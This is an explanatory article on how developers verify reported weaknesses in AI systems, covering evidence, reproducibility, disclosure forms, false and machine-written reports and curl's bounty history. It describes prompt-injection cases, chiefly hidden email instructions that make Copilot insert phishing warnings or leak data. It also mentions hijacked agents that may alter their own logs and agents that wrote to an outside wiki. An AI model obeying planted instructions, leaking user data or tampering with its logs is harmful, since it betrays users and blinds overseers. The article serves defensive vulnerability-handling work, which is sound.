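# Verifying Reported Weaknesses in AI Systems: Reproduction, Review of Evidence, False Reports and Duplicates

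## From report to verified finding: the stages and the terms

Verifying a reported weakness in an AI system means deciding whether the described behaviour happened and whether it counts as a failure. A *report* is an unverified claim about such a weakness, sent to a developer or a coordinating body. Researchers, customers and ordinary users report that a system leaked data, gave dangerous instructions, misbehaved while acting on its own, or followed instructions from someone with no authority to give them. A report becomes a *verified finding* once evidence shows that the behaviour occurred, that the system in question produced it, and that it breaks a stated standard.

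Suppose an AI office assistant summarises email. A stranger sends an employee a routine business message containing a passage that the assistant can read but the employee cannot see. The passage contains an instruction to end the summary with a security warning and a link. When the employee asks for a summary, the warning appears in the assistant's own panel and looks like a notice from the software company. This is *prompt injection*, in which an AI system follows instructions planted in material it reads.

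In January 2026, the security company Permiso reported a case of this kind to Microsoft, involving Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The timeline in Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* covers the report nearly from start to finish.

### The stages and the people

*Intake* came on 23 January, when Permiso sent its report with demonstrations. *Screening*, or triage, is the first sorting of reports by validity, urgency and owner. Microsoft acknowledged this report after three days and arranged a call. For *rerunning*, Permiso supplied further test cases on the call for three places where Copilot summarises email, and on 28 January Microsoft confirmed that it had reproduced the behaviour itself. In *judging* the report, Microsoft classed the behaviour as a prompt injection attack, and over the next two days it traced contributing causes to the way some email programs display content and handle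 links. The timeline has no separate date for *comparison with known issues*. The *decision* was to repair, and Microsoft rolled out the changes between 17 February and 11 March. *Disclosure* came on 12 March, when Microsoft published an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Permiso published its account.

Microsoft took five of the forty-eight days between report and publication to reproduce the failure, which is fast. The security blog Embrace The Red reported a different Copilot weakness to Microsoft on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft confirmed that it had reproduced it twenty-seven days later, according to the timeline in the blog's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*.

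Real cases do not always follow this order. *Report Validation*, guidance from CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, puts scope (whether the recipient deals with this kind of case) before credibility, because nobody needs to test a claim that would fall outside the recipient's remit even if true. A case can also return to an earlier stage. On the bug bounty platform HackerOne, "triaged" means that someone has validated the report and passed it on for repair, but HackerOne's *Report States* allows for the rare triaged report that further review shows to be a duplicate. The software company GitLab sets out a "trust but verify" rule in its *HackerOne Process*, under which HackerOne's staff check incoming reports and GitLab's own staff then check them again.

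Four roles recur. The *reporter* sends the claim and is often, but not always, the person who found the weakness. The *triager* sorts reports first and may work for the developer or for a platform the developer hires. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of how machine-written reports affect this work, says that triagers check whether an attacker could exploit the weakness, assess its impact, and remove duplicates and spurious claims. The *developer* makes or maintains the system; writers on software security usually say "vendor". The *coordinator* is a third party that helps the others work together, which matters most when a weakness affects several companies.

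CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adds the *deployer*, whoever has to install the repair. The developer of a hosted assistant is largely, but not entirely, its own deployer. For example, the public record of the email case, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), lists older versions of the Copilot app for Android as affected, and these stay on a phone until somebody updates the app.

### Four questions

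Under the stages lie four questions.

- **Did it happen?** Did this system, on the occasion described, produce the output or take the action that the reporter shows?
- **Does it happen again?** Can someone else obtain the same failure under stated conditions?
- **Is it a failure?** Does the behaviour break some standard, written or implied, that the system should meet?
- **Is it new?** Does the recipient already have this weakness from another reporter, or from its own work?

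Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Embrace The Red had also shown that a planted document could make the consumer version of Copilot reveal stored facts about its user. A few weeks before presenting the work at a conference, Embrace The Red tried the attack again and found that Copilot now blocked the document every time. Microsoft said it had reproduced the attack some months earlier but no longer could.

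Behaviour can also recur reliably without being a failure worth reporting. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some messages, so the developer learns very little from a report of one missed message, however often that message gets through. The developer would learn more from a report of an easy way to get any message through.

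A duplicate report can be true, and Intigriti, another bounty platform, counts duplicates in the reporter's favour when it calculates what share of their reports were valid, according to its *Submission states & close reasons*. A duplicate can also be false, since the earlier report may have been wrong too. Novelty determines who gets the credit and whether the developer has new work to do, but it has no bearing on whether a report is true, so it is not part of the definition of a verified finding.

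A report can describe a real, repeatable failure that is serious enough to fix and still be out of scope for a bounty. In August 2025 the researcher Adam Logue reported a way to extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Microsoft had trouble reproducing it at first, confirmed it on 8 September after Logue sent video evidence, and fixed it by 26 September. Logue received no reward because the product was outside the bounty programme.

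A successful rerun is usually the best reason to believe the reporter's account of the original incident, but it does not prove that account. Showing that an assistant can leak a document does not show that it leaked a particular customer's document in March. CERT/CC similarly tells analysts to judge whether a vulnerability exists separately from the reporter's claims about its impact, because a report can be right about one and wrong about the other.

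Whether a weakness counts as new also depends on how closely it is compared with earlier ones. Permiso pointed to a similar technique that others had documented against Google's Gemini. In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had described an earlier Copilot email attack, reported that January, as an extended variant of something already seen in a dozen products. Although the general pattern was known, Permiso's route through this product was new, and Microsoft gave the report its own catalogue entry.

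### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. The wording follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed twelve reporting systems and built a common form for sending one report to many recipients. In that paper, *flaw* is the broadest of the four terms, since a flaw requires neither an attacker nor any harm so far.

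A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to harm, with or without an attacker. The terms are used loosely. Longpre and colleagues define both in the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and say only that safety engineers use "hazard" while security professionals use "vulnerability". In practice, it is more useful to distinguish them by whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Longpre and colleagues' own form relies on this distinction and includes an early question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

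An *incident* is a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred. The form also asks about this. For the email case, the answers are that an attacker could use the flaw and that no harm is known. GCVE reproduces an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none" as of 16 March 2026. The flaw is therefore a vulnerability without a known incident. This distinction is easy to miss once attackers take up a method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has since found phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants. Such an email is evidence of an attempted attack, but further evidence is needed to show that an assistant obeyed and that someone lost something as a result.

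The word "flaw" is needed because "vulnerability" is too narrow. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit and that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. The email case fits because it could disclose private information. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one group does not obviously fit, and neither does a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to someone who asked in good faith.

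Cattell and colleagues define a flaw differently, as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This gives reviewers a clear standard if the developer has written down the intent and scope, so Cattell and colleagues also ask for fuller documentation of both. Where the developer has written little, a definition that includes implied policies catches more flaws but leads to more argument over what the policy was.

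### Where the practice comes from

Most of this vocabulary comes from software security. *Coordinated disclosure* is an agreement between the finder of a weakness and the affected developers on when and how to make it public, so that a fix exists before attackers learn of the problem. CERT/CC has coordinated such disclosures since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports under published rules, often through a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti. AI developers adopted these arrangements, at first mostly for conventional software faults. Cattell and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2023 programme on Bugcrowd as covering flaws in infrastructure, meaning the software around the model.

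### Why reports about AI are harder to check

With ordinary software, a reporter can often hand over a version number and an input that crashes the program, and the recipient can run it and see the crash. For example, *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI tools had discovered by fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of unusual inputs. Before submission, each case was rerun on the latest version and reviewed internally. The maintainers had reached a definite verdict on 39 reports and accepted 37. Of the two they rejected, one described a weakness they did not think worth fixing, and the other appeared only with special diagnostic tools switched on. Careful preparation must explain part of this high acceptance rate, but so must the fact that crashes are easy to recognise.

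Reports about AI systems are less clear-cut because the same request can produce a failure on one attempt and a correct answer on the next. Permiso found that the summary button in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, sometimes flagged the planted text and sometimes summarised the message normally, while Copilot in Teams, the company's chat program, was the most likely to comply. One rerun that doesn't reproduce the failure is therefore weak evidence against a report. For flaws in a model's outputs, Longpre and Appel recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reporters state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. *AIFaultBench* (2026), a collection of real faults in AI software, used a stricter test. It fixed the random settings and counted a bug as reproduced only if all three runs matched the report. An output failure that occurs independently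 in half of all runs would pass that test one time in eight.

The deployed system also changes without notice. Most commercial models run on the developer's own servers. Cattell and colleagues point out that users cannot see which version they are using, and that a problem can no longer be reproduced after it is repaired. If an outsider can no longer reproduce a failure, the developer may have repaired it, an unrelated update may have removed it, or the report may have been wrong from the start. Hosted software generally has this problem, and continual retraining makes it worse.

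Often there is no specification to violate. Cattell and colleagues observe that a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. They give Facebook's moderation system as a hard case, because reviewers would have to distinguish a breach of its intricate rules from an understandable mistake. They expect reporters to submit examples that look damning but reveal no flaw in the system, and developers to dismiss valid reports on statistical grounds that no outsider can check. The email case was easier to judge because hardly anyone would argue that a stranger should be able to write part of an employee's summary. People seldom agree that much about reports of bias, tone or borderline advice.

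### What each outcome means

A report can end, or pause, in six ways.

| Outcome | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Someone other than the reporter has established the behaviour and judged it a failure | How often it occurs, whether anyone has exploited it, when a repair will come |
| Not reproduced | The recipient tried and did not obtain the failure | Whether it happened to the reporter, and whether it still happens under other conditions |
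| Not a failure | The behaviour breaks no standard that the recipient accepts | Whether it breaks someone else's |
| Duplicate | The recipient already has this weakness on file | Whether the earlier report was true |
| Out of scope | The programme does not cover this system or this kind of weakness | Whether the claim is true |
| Needs more information | The recipient cannot decide yet | All four questions |

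"Not reproduced" is the outcome people most often misread. The definition in Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* limits it to the information given, and the one in Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* limits it to the present time. The outcome can also depend on the resources available to the people trying to reproduce the report. In one group of 118 reports that the *AIFaultBench* team examined, 46 required hardware, data, credentials or other resources that the team did not have.

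The platforms' own labels are less precise than the six outcomes, and readers of their statistics have to allow for that. Bugcrowd marks an out-of-scope report "invalid", the same word it uses for one that nobody could reproduce. Intigriti's "not applicable" can mean that the behaviour is not reproducible, that the claim is incorrect, or that the behaviour is not a security vulnerability in context. Intigriti does warn its customers not to use "not applicable" and "out of scope" interchangeably. HackerOne's "informative" often means a known issue or a risk the company has accepted. It can also mean that the reporter stopped answering, because a report that waits more than thirty days for further information automatically closes as informative, whether or not the weakness was real.

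## What a report must contain before anyone can check it

Imagine a fictional office assistant, Harbour, that can read a user's email and send messages. Its developer receives this report:

> Your assistant sent my client's private file to a stranger.
> I only asked it to tidy my inbox.
> This is critical, see screenshot.

The reporter may be telling the truth, but the triager has nothing to rerun, cannot find the conversation in the company's records, and does not know whether the file went out once in a hundred tries or every time. The triager can fairly respond only by asking for more information, and the product may change while they correspond.

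### What each item lets a reviewer do

Microsoft asks for the product and version in its general bounty terms, but an AI product needs a fuller description. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, a name that covers several model families, versions and modes. People use these through a website, an API (the interface programs use to call a model directly) or other companies' products.

A reviewer needs the exact *model and version* to load the same system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these details also let the reviewer group the report with others about that system. If the product hides the version, the reporter can copy whatever the settings menu displays and add the exact time, from which the developer can usually work out the version. The *access channel* matters because a website adds instructions, filters and tools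 that a bare API call may lack, so a reviewer who reruns a website failure through the API may be testing a different system.

The *date and time* let the developer look up what was running. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and an undated complaint about flattery could describe the model before or after that update. An old report may also arrive after the developer has deleted the evidence. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. *Location* can affect which laws apply, and some developers wanted the reporter's country because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

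*System instructions*, or the system prompt, are text that a developer or deployer places before every conversation. In May 2025, a change to this text led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A reviewer who tested the same model without that text would probably have seen nothing odd. Website users normally cannot see the system instructions and should say so in their report, while someone who built a product on the API can include them. *Settings* include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and whether the assistant can draw on memories of earlier conversations. A reviewer who knows the settings can recreate the conditions but may not get the same words.

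A *full transcript* starts with the first message, so the reviewer can see whether the reporter had asked the system to play a role or had pasted in the text it later "leaked". *Files* should be submitted as originals. In Permiso's Copilot case, a reporter who retyped only the visible text of the email would have left out the cause.

The *number of attempts* and the *number of failures* together give the failure rate. OpenAI needs both numbers because its Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the behaviour recurs at least half the time. The last item is the *policy* that the reporter believes the system broke, which gives the reviewer a standard to apply. Some researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues also wanted a field for the behaviour the reporter expected, which helps when there is no written policy.

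For a hosted product, a conversation ID can supply much of this. Microsoft asks people who report flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot to get the ID by typing a short command and to flag the conversation with the thumbs-down button. For its wider AI bounty, Microsoft asks for the ID in the steps to reproduce. The developer can use the ID to find its own record of the exchange, if it still has one. The reporter still needs to say what should have happened and how many other attempts there were.

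### What the existing forms collect

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, incident databases and security researchers. The table compares FLARE-AI with the twelve systems they surveyed, mostly as those systems were between July 2025 and January 2026. The last column shows how many of 29 kinds of information each system collects.

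| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic, form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| OpenAI, form for reporting content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| OECD framework for governments | 7 | 29 | 21 |
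| Google, AI bounty form | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields on a reporting form is a poor guide to how much the recipient learns. OpenAI's seven-field form covers more kinds of information than the AI Incident Database's nineteen-field form. Developers said they needed the model, version, access channel and location to repair a flaw, but most reporting systems have a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, since that affects how fast they must act, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for this.

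Security researchers warned that too many compulsory questions would put people off reporting. FLARE-AI, the common form that Longpre and colleagues built, therefore has a required core of six items: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Early answers about harm and malicious use determine which further fields appear, so reporters see questions about attackers only when an attacker could be involved. Reporters can answer "unknown" and can attach files, each with its own description.

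The weakness of this design is that most of what a reviewer needs to reproduce a failure is optional. The optional fields listed in the paper's appendices include the steps to reproduce, the session identifier, the evidence files and the statistics on how often the failure occurs. The Harbour message could become a complete FLARE-AI report with very little extra work, and a reviewer still could not check it. A sample report in the appendices, included to show the file format, names GPT-3.5-Turbo in its system field without a dated version, but its description concerns data extracted from two other models, ada and babbage. A recipient would have to ask for clarification, which is possible only if the reporter left a way to reply. Longpre and colleagues list a reporter identifier as required in one place but describe contact details as optional in another.

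Little is known about how well FLARE-AI works in practice. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the team fixed the confusing terms and missing options that these tests revealed. The team has not yet measured whether the form brings in more reports, speeds up triage or improves coordination compared with existing systems. It also consulted mainly North American and European organisations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the public release in July, when FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

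### Which evidence is easiest to fake or select

Bounty staff accept many kinds of proof. Lynn Miyashita of Microsoft mentioned video, screenshots and written steps on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024). These differ in how easily a reporter can forge a record of something that never happened, and in how easily a reporter can leave out true records that would change the conclusion. The ranking below is based on who controls each record, not on measured rates of forgery.

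| Evidence | How easy to forge | How easy to select |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Very easy; anyone can edit a web page in the browser before capturing it | Very easy; it shows one moment |
| Video | Harder, though the camera can film an edited page | Easy; filming can start after the set-up, and the reporter chooses the take |
| Shared conversation link | Hard, if the link leads to the developer's own site | Easy; the reporter chooses the conversation, and settings or memories may not appear |
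| Raw log from the reporter | Easy, since it is usually plain text, unless it has IDs that the developer can look up | Hard, if it covers every attempt |
| Developer-side log | Hard for the reporter, possible for the developer | Hard for the reporter; the developer chooses what outsiders see |

A raw log is weaker than a shared link as proof that a conversation took place, but much stronger as an account of what usually happens. A raw log with a conversation ID for every attempt has both strengths, and a reporter can produce one without special access. Weak evidence is still worth sending, as Adam Logue's video to Microsoft showed.

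Developer-side logs are the best evidence for reviewers inside the company, but outsiders rarely see them. For example, a flaw called EchoLeak let a malicious email make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues found that the public advisories described what happened but left out the records needed to explain why Copilot complied. Sometimes a third party holds a log that neither the developer nor outside reviewers control. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites.

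### Counting every attempt

If a system fails in 2% of runs, a reporter who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of seeing at least one failure and will see four on average. If the reporter sends only those four transcripts, they are genuine but suggest that the system fails every time. A log of all 200 attempts shows the reviewer how many of them failed.

The reporter's log of attempts must include correct answers, refusals, timeouts and abandoned attempts as well as failures. Before the count begins, the reporter settles on the exact request and decides what will count as a failure. Attempts made while the reporter was still changing the wording go in a separate list. Each counted attempt gets a number, a time and a conversation ID, so a gap in the numbering reveals a missing entry. A dishonest reporter could still renumber the list, or use a second account for attempts that didn't produce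 the failure, so the developer should compare the log with its own records of the account for the same hours. Leaving out those attempts then takes deliberate falsification, which the developer has a fair chance of noticing.

### What an agent's failure needs in addition

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files or sending email. Its failure may depend on dozens of steps and on what it found at each one, so a transcript of the conversation with the user is only part of the record.

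The reviewer first needs the starting state of the agent's environment, including the messages in the mailbox, the files in the folder and what the agent had stored in memory. Without this, a second run is a different task. The reviewer also needs each *tool call* (a request the agent made to another program), with the exact details sent and the result returned. If Harbour sent a file to the wrong person, the call shows whether the agent chose that address or the email program misdirected the message. The results of earlier calls show whether the address came from the user or from a stranger's email. Ezell and colleagues advise developers to record each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it.

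Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew up a longer list from the views of 23 experts. It separates the tools an agent could use from those it did use. It also separates the freedom the agent's designers allowed from the freedom it had at the time, which shows whether a person approved the harmful step. The list includes the identity under which the agent made each call, because an agent acting with its user's permissions can reach things that an agent with its own account cannot. The list is preliminary and leaves open which entries should be compulsory.

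An agent's log can be misleading. It may record a click on part of a web page without showing that the "approve" button was there. An attacker may have planted false information in the agent's memory long before the failure, and the six months for which EU law requires certain logs to be kept may pass before anyone notices. A hijacked agent may also alter its own logs, so the safest record is one that the agent cannot write to. Developers may also hold the model's written reasoning, which can help explain a failure, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

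### Private and illegal material

Logs this complete often contain other people's data. Reporters can mostly avoid this by testing on their own accounts, which OpenAI requires for any account used as the victim, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Test accounts also provide better evidence. If a reporter puts a random code in an invented client record and the code later appears in a stranger's inbox, reviewers can rule out that the assistant guessed it.

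When the failure happened on a real account, Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the report, while the developer keeps the complete one for investigators who ask. Replacing each name with a consistent label helps, since blanking out whole passages can remove the one that caused the failure. Pustozerova and colleagues also separate evidence worth keeping from evidence worth disclosing, partly because an attacker might cause an incident just so that the compulsory report exposes the victim's secrets.

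Reports involving sexual abuse images of children need different handling because possessing or sending such an image, even as evidence, may be a crime. This can include synthetic images. Of the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this within its reporting process, although Google directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content. Child-safety organisations suggested that reporters send evidence to bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, following that body's instructions. Reporters would then send FLARE-AI only a separate notice that names the model and flags the risk, without images or prompts. The finished form instead refuses the report if the reporter answers yes to an opening question about such material, and directs the reporter to the authorities. Reviewers also cannot confirm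 these reports by rerunning the test as usual, because a successful rerun would create more of the material.

### The Harbour report, made checkable

The same reporter could have sent this instead:

| Item | What the reporter supplies |
|---|---|
| System | Harbour Pro, app version 4.2.1; the app does not display the underlying model |
| Access channel | Windows app, business account; not tried on the website or API |
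| Original event | 9 November 2026, 09:12 UTC, Ireland; conversation ID; transcript with the client's name replaced by "Client A" |
| Later tests | 12 November, 14:05 to 16:40 UTC, on two accounts that the reporter owns |
| Settings | Memory off; permission to send email on; system instructions not visible |
| Starting state | Copy of a test mailbox with twelve messages, one of them from outside and containing hidden text; one invented client file with a random code; both restored before each run |
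| Request | The same sentence each time, asking the assistant to tidy the inbox |
| Results | 20 runs: file sent 7 times, not sent 11 times, 2 timeouts; 9 earlier trial runs in a separate list |
| Evidence | Conversation IDs for all 29 runs; the app's log of each tool call and its result; the emails as they reached the second account |
| Standard | Harbour's help page, which promises that the assistant will ask before sending files outside the company |
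| Publicity | Not yet public |

The reporter does not diagnose the failure and does not need to, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a model's training or its system instructions caused it, as researchers pointed out to Longpre and colleagues. Reporting the count honestly weakens the reporter's case, since seven failures in twenty runs is 35%, which would fall short of OpenAI's threshold for agent hijacking. Seven screenshots alone would have hidden the shortfall. Harbour's triager can now restore the mailbox, send the same request and look for the code in the second account.

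## Screening out fabricated, mistaken and machine-written reports

A carefully completed form used to be modest evidence that the reporter had done the work. It is much weaker evidence now, because a language model can write the whole Harbour report in seconds, including made-up results for all twenty runs, without anyone opening the app. The developer needs far longer to restore a mailbox and repeat the test, so triagers look for quick ways to tell which reports deserve that effort.

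Whether a machine wrote a report is a poor test of whether the report is true. Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead developer of curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, used to spot machine-written reports by their politeness, perfect English and many bullet points. By autumn 2026, he wrote, every report reaching curl involved AI to some extent, and the reports were typically accurate. When nearly all reporters use AI, those signs no longer help separate true reports from false ones.

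### Kinds of false report and the cheapest check for each

Some reporters send invented evidence, often without knowing that a model made it up. In May 2025 curl received a report of an attack using HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. Brockmeier (2026) writes in *Open source security in spite of AI* that the function named in the report did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted wasting far too much time on it, although searching the source code for the function's name would have taken seconds. The quickest check is to look up one detail that must exist if the report is true. For Harbour, that would be a conversation ID. If the record is missing, the reviewer should ask about it before rejecting the report,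 since the developer may have deleted it on schedule.

An *honest misreading* starts from something the reporter really saw. Stenberg says people often report strange behaviour in curl that the documentation already explains or warns about, so a triager can check for a misreading by searching the documentation. A Harbour user might see the assistant mention her employer's name and suspect a leak from another account, when she gave the name herself a month ago and the memory feature saved it. The triager only needs to look at her memory settings. Some reports of documented behaviour are still valid, because a developer can document a dangerous behaviour without fixing it.

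With AI systems, a reporter may also mistake a statement the model invented for fact. Suppose someone asks Harbour for its hidden system instructions and gets back a page of rules. The reporter is honest and the transcript is genuine, but the model may have made up the rules. The developer can quickly check them against the real instructions. An outsider can ask again in several new conversations. Contradictory answers suggest that the model is inventing the rules. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the rules are real, because a model can invent the same plausible rules repeatedly. If Harbour claims to have emailed a file to a stranger, the log of its tool calls shows whether it did.

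Some reports are *correct observations with no security consequence*, which curl's maintainers call "just a bug". To identify them, the triager can ask what the behaviour lets an attacker do that they could not do anyway. Flaws in AI systems can also cause harm without an attacker, so the triager should check for that before closing the report.

Last, a reporter may send a *theoretical claim* that nobody has tested. For example, a model may flag a line of code as dangerous without checking whether an attacker's input can ever reach it. With Harbour, a reporter might argue that because the assistant reads web pages, a web page could take control of it. This is plausible but unproven. The easiest check is to ask for a run in which it happened, and until one arrives the fair outcome is "needs more information".

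### What happened at curl

The fullest public account of how false reports have changed comes from the curl project. Stenberg estimates that up to 30 billion copies of the program and its code library exist in phones, cars, televisions and other products. The project's bug bounty opened in 2019 and paid between $500 and $10,000 for a valid report. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

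Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of the reports curl received that year were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-made reports, and that only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The team suspected that many other poor reports were also machine-written but could not show it. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each, and some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. Even at the low end, the team spent an hour and a half of work per report, or about thirty hours for every genuine vulnerability.

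Stenberg added a box to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned users, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. By early 2026 he estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was genuine, compared with one in six in earlier years.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. Stenberg said this was an attempt to remove the incentive to submit fabricated ones. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) called that move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

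The quality of reports then improved, which surprised the maintainers. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. The evidence that ending the bounty caused this improvement is weak. In early February, Stenberg had seen little sign that it was making a difference. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were the main cause.

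Better reports turned out to be harder to handle. According to the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a fabricated report can be dismissed once someone notices that a function it describes doesn't exist, whereas a detailed account of a real oddity takes hours or days to assess. By late spring curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg worried about his colleagues' health. The project took no vulnerability reports in July, a break announced two weeks beforehand in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026). Since 26 October it has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity reports in public, so that more people can help assess them.

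On 5 November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, sent curl a single batch of 45 findings. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was completely wrong, since its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability the finding described.

| Reports to curl | Volume | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other shares |
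|---|---|---|---|
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | About 20% AI slop |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Slop no longer a problem |
| 2026 before the November batch | More than one a day by late spring | Above 11% on average | About 43% just bugs |
| OSS-Scanner batch, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% just bugs, 7% not bugs, 2% wrong |

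In the latest estimate, Stenberg describes invented reports as "practically gone" but gives no percentage. If the April rate of confirmed vulnerabilities held through the year, roughly two in five reports were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs. These would include misreadings and duplicates. The batch's share of bugs that were not vulnerabilities was high partly because the maintainers had recently raised the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability.

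A good demonstration can make even a complicated report quick to confirm. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst curl flaws in years and included a packaged environment in which anyone could run the attack. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

### What carries over to AI systems

The curl figures all describe reports about ordinary software, so they don't show what mix to expect for a chatbot or an agent. But reports about AI systems can also cost far less to produce than to check. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Half an hour of an engineer's time on each would have cost $128,000. Someone could just as cheaply have a model write hundreds of reports of supposed *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards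 are meant to block.

The quick checks carry over less well to hosted assistants. Anyone can search curl's source code, but only the assistant's developer can look up a conversation ID or read the system instructions.

Google's experience shows that a failed rerun does little to settle whether a report is true. The company began paying for reports about its generative-AI products in October 2023. Brown and Jaycox (2024) write in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it received over 140 reports in the first year and paid out more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's wider bounty programme. When the bounty staff could not reproduce a report, they could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was in error, or the failure happened only about once in a hundred tries, in which case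 a single rerun would miss it about 99 times out of 100.

"One in six" therefore only approximates the share of reports that were true, because a real failure may lead to no change, and jailbreaks, which many researchers were investigating, were out of scope whether they worked or not. Brown and Jaycox do not divide the other five-sixths into invented, mistaken and unimportant reports, so they provide no AI counterpart to curl's breakdown. One in six is still a reasonable starting figure for working out what a screen does, and it is close to curl's rate.

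### What a screen does to the pile

Suppose 100 of 600 reports are valid, and a screen correctly classifies 90% of the valid reports and 90% of the invalid ones.

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Pass the screen | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Discarded | 10 | 450 | 460 |

Of the 140 reports that pass the screen and reach a reviewer, only 90 (64%) are valid, even though the screen is "90% accurate", because invalid reports outnumbered valid ones five to one at the start. The screen also rejected a tenth of the valid reports.

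The general formula, with *p* as the share of valid reports on arrival, *a* as the share of valid reports that the screen passes and *b* as the share of invalid reports that it stops, is:

share valid after screening = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*))

At curl's 2025 rate of one valid report in 20, only 32% of the reports that pass the same screen would be valid. A programme that copies another's screen can therefore get much worse results.

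The two 90% figures also affect different things. If the screen stops 95% of invalid reports instead of 90%, the share of valid reports in the passing pile rises from 64% to 78%, but the screen still loses ten valid findings. If it instead passes 95% of valid reports, it loses only five, but the share of valid reports in the pile rises only to 66%. A buyer can't work out both rates from a single "accuracy" figure for a triage tool.

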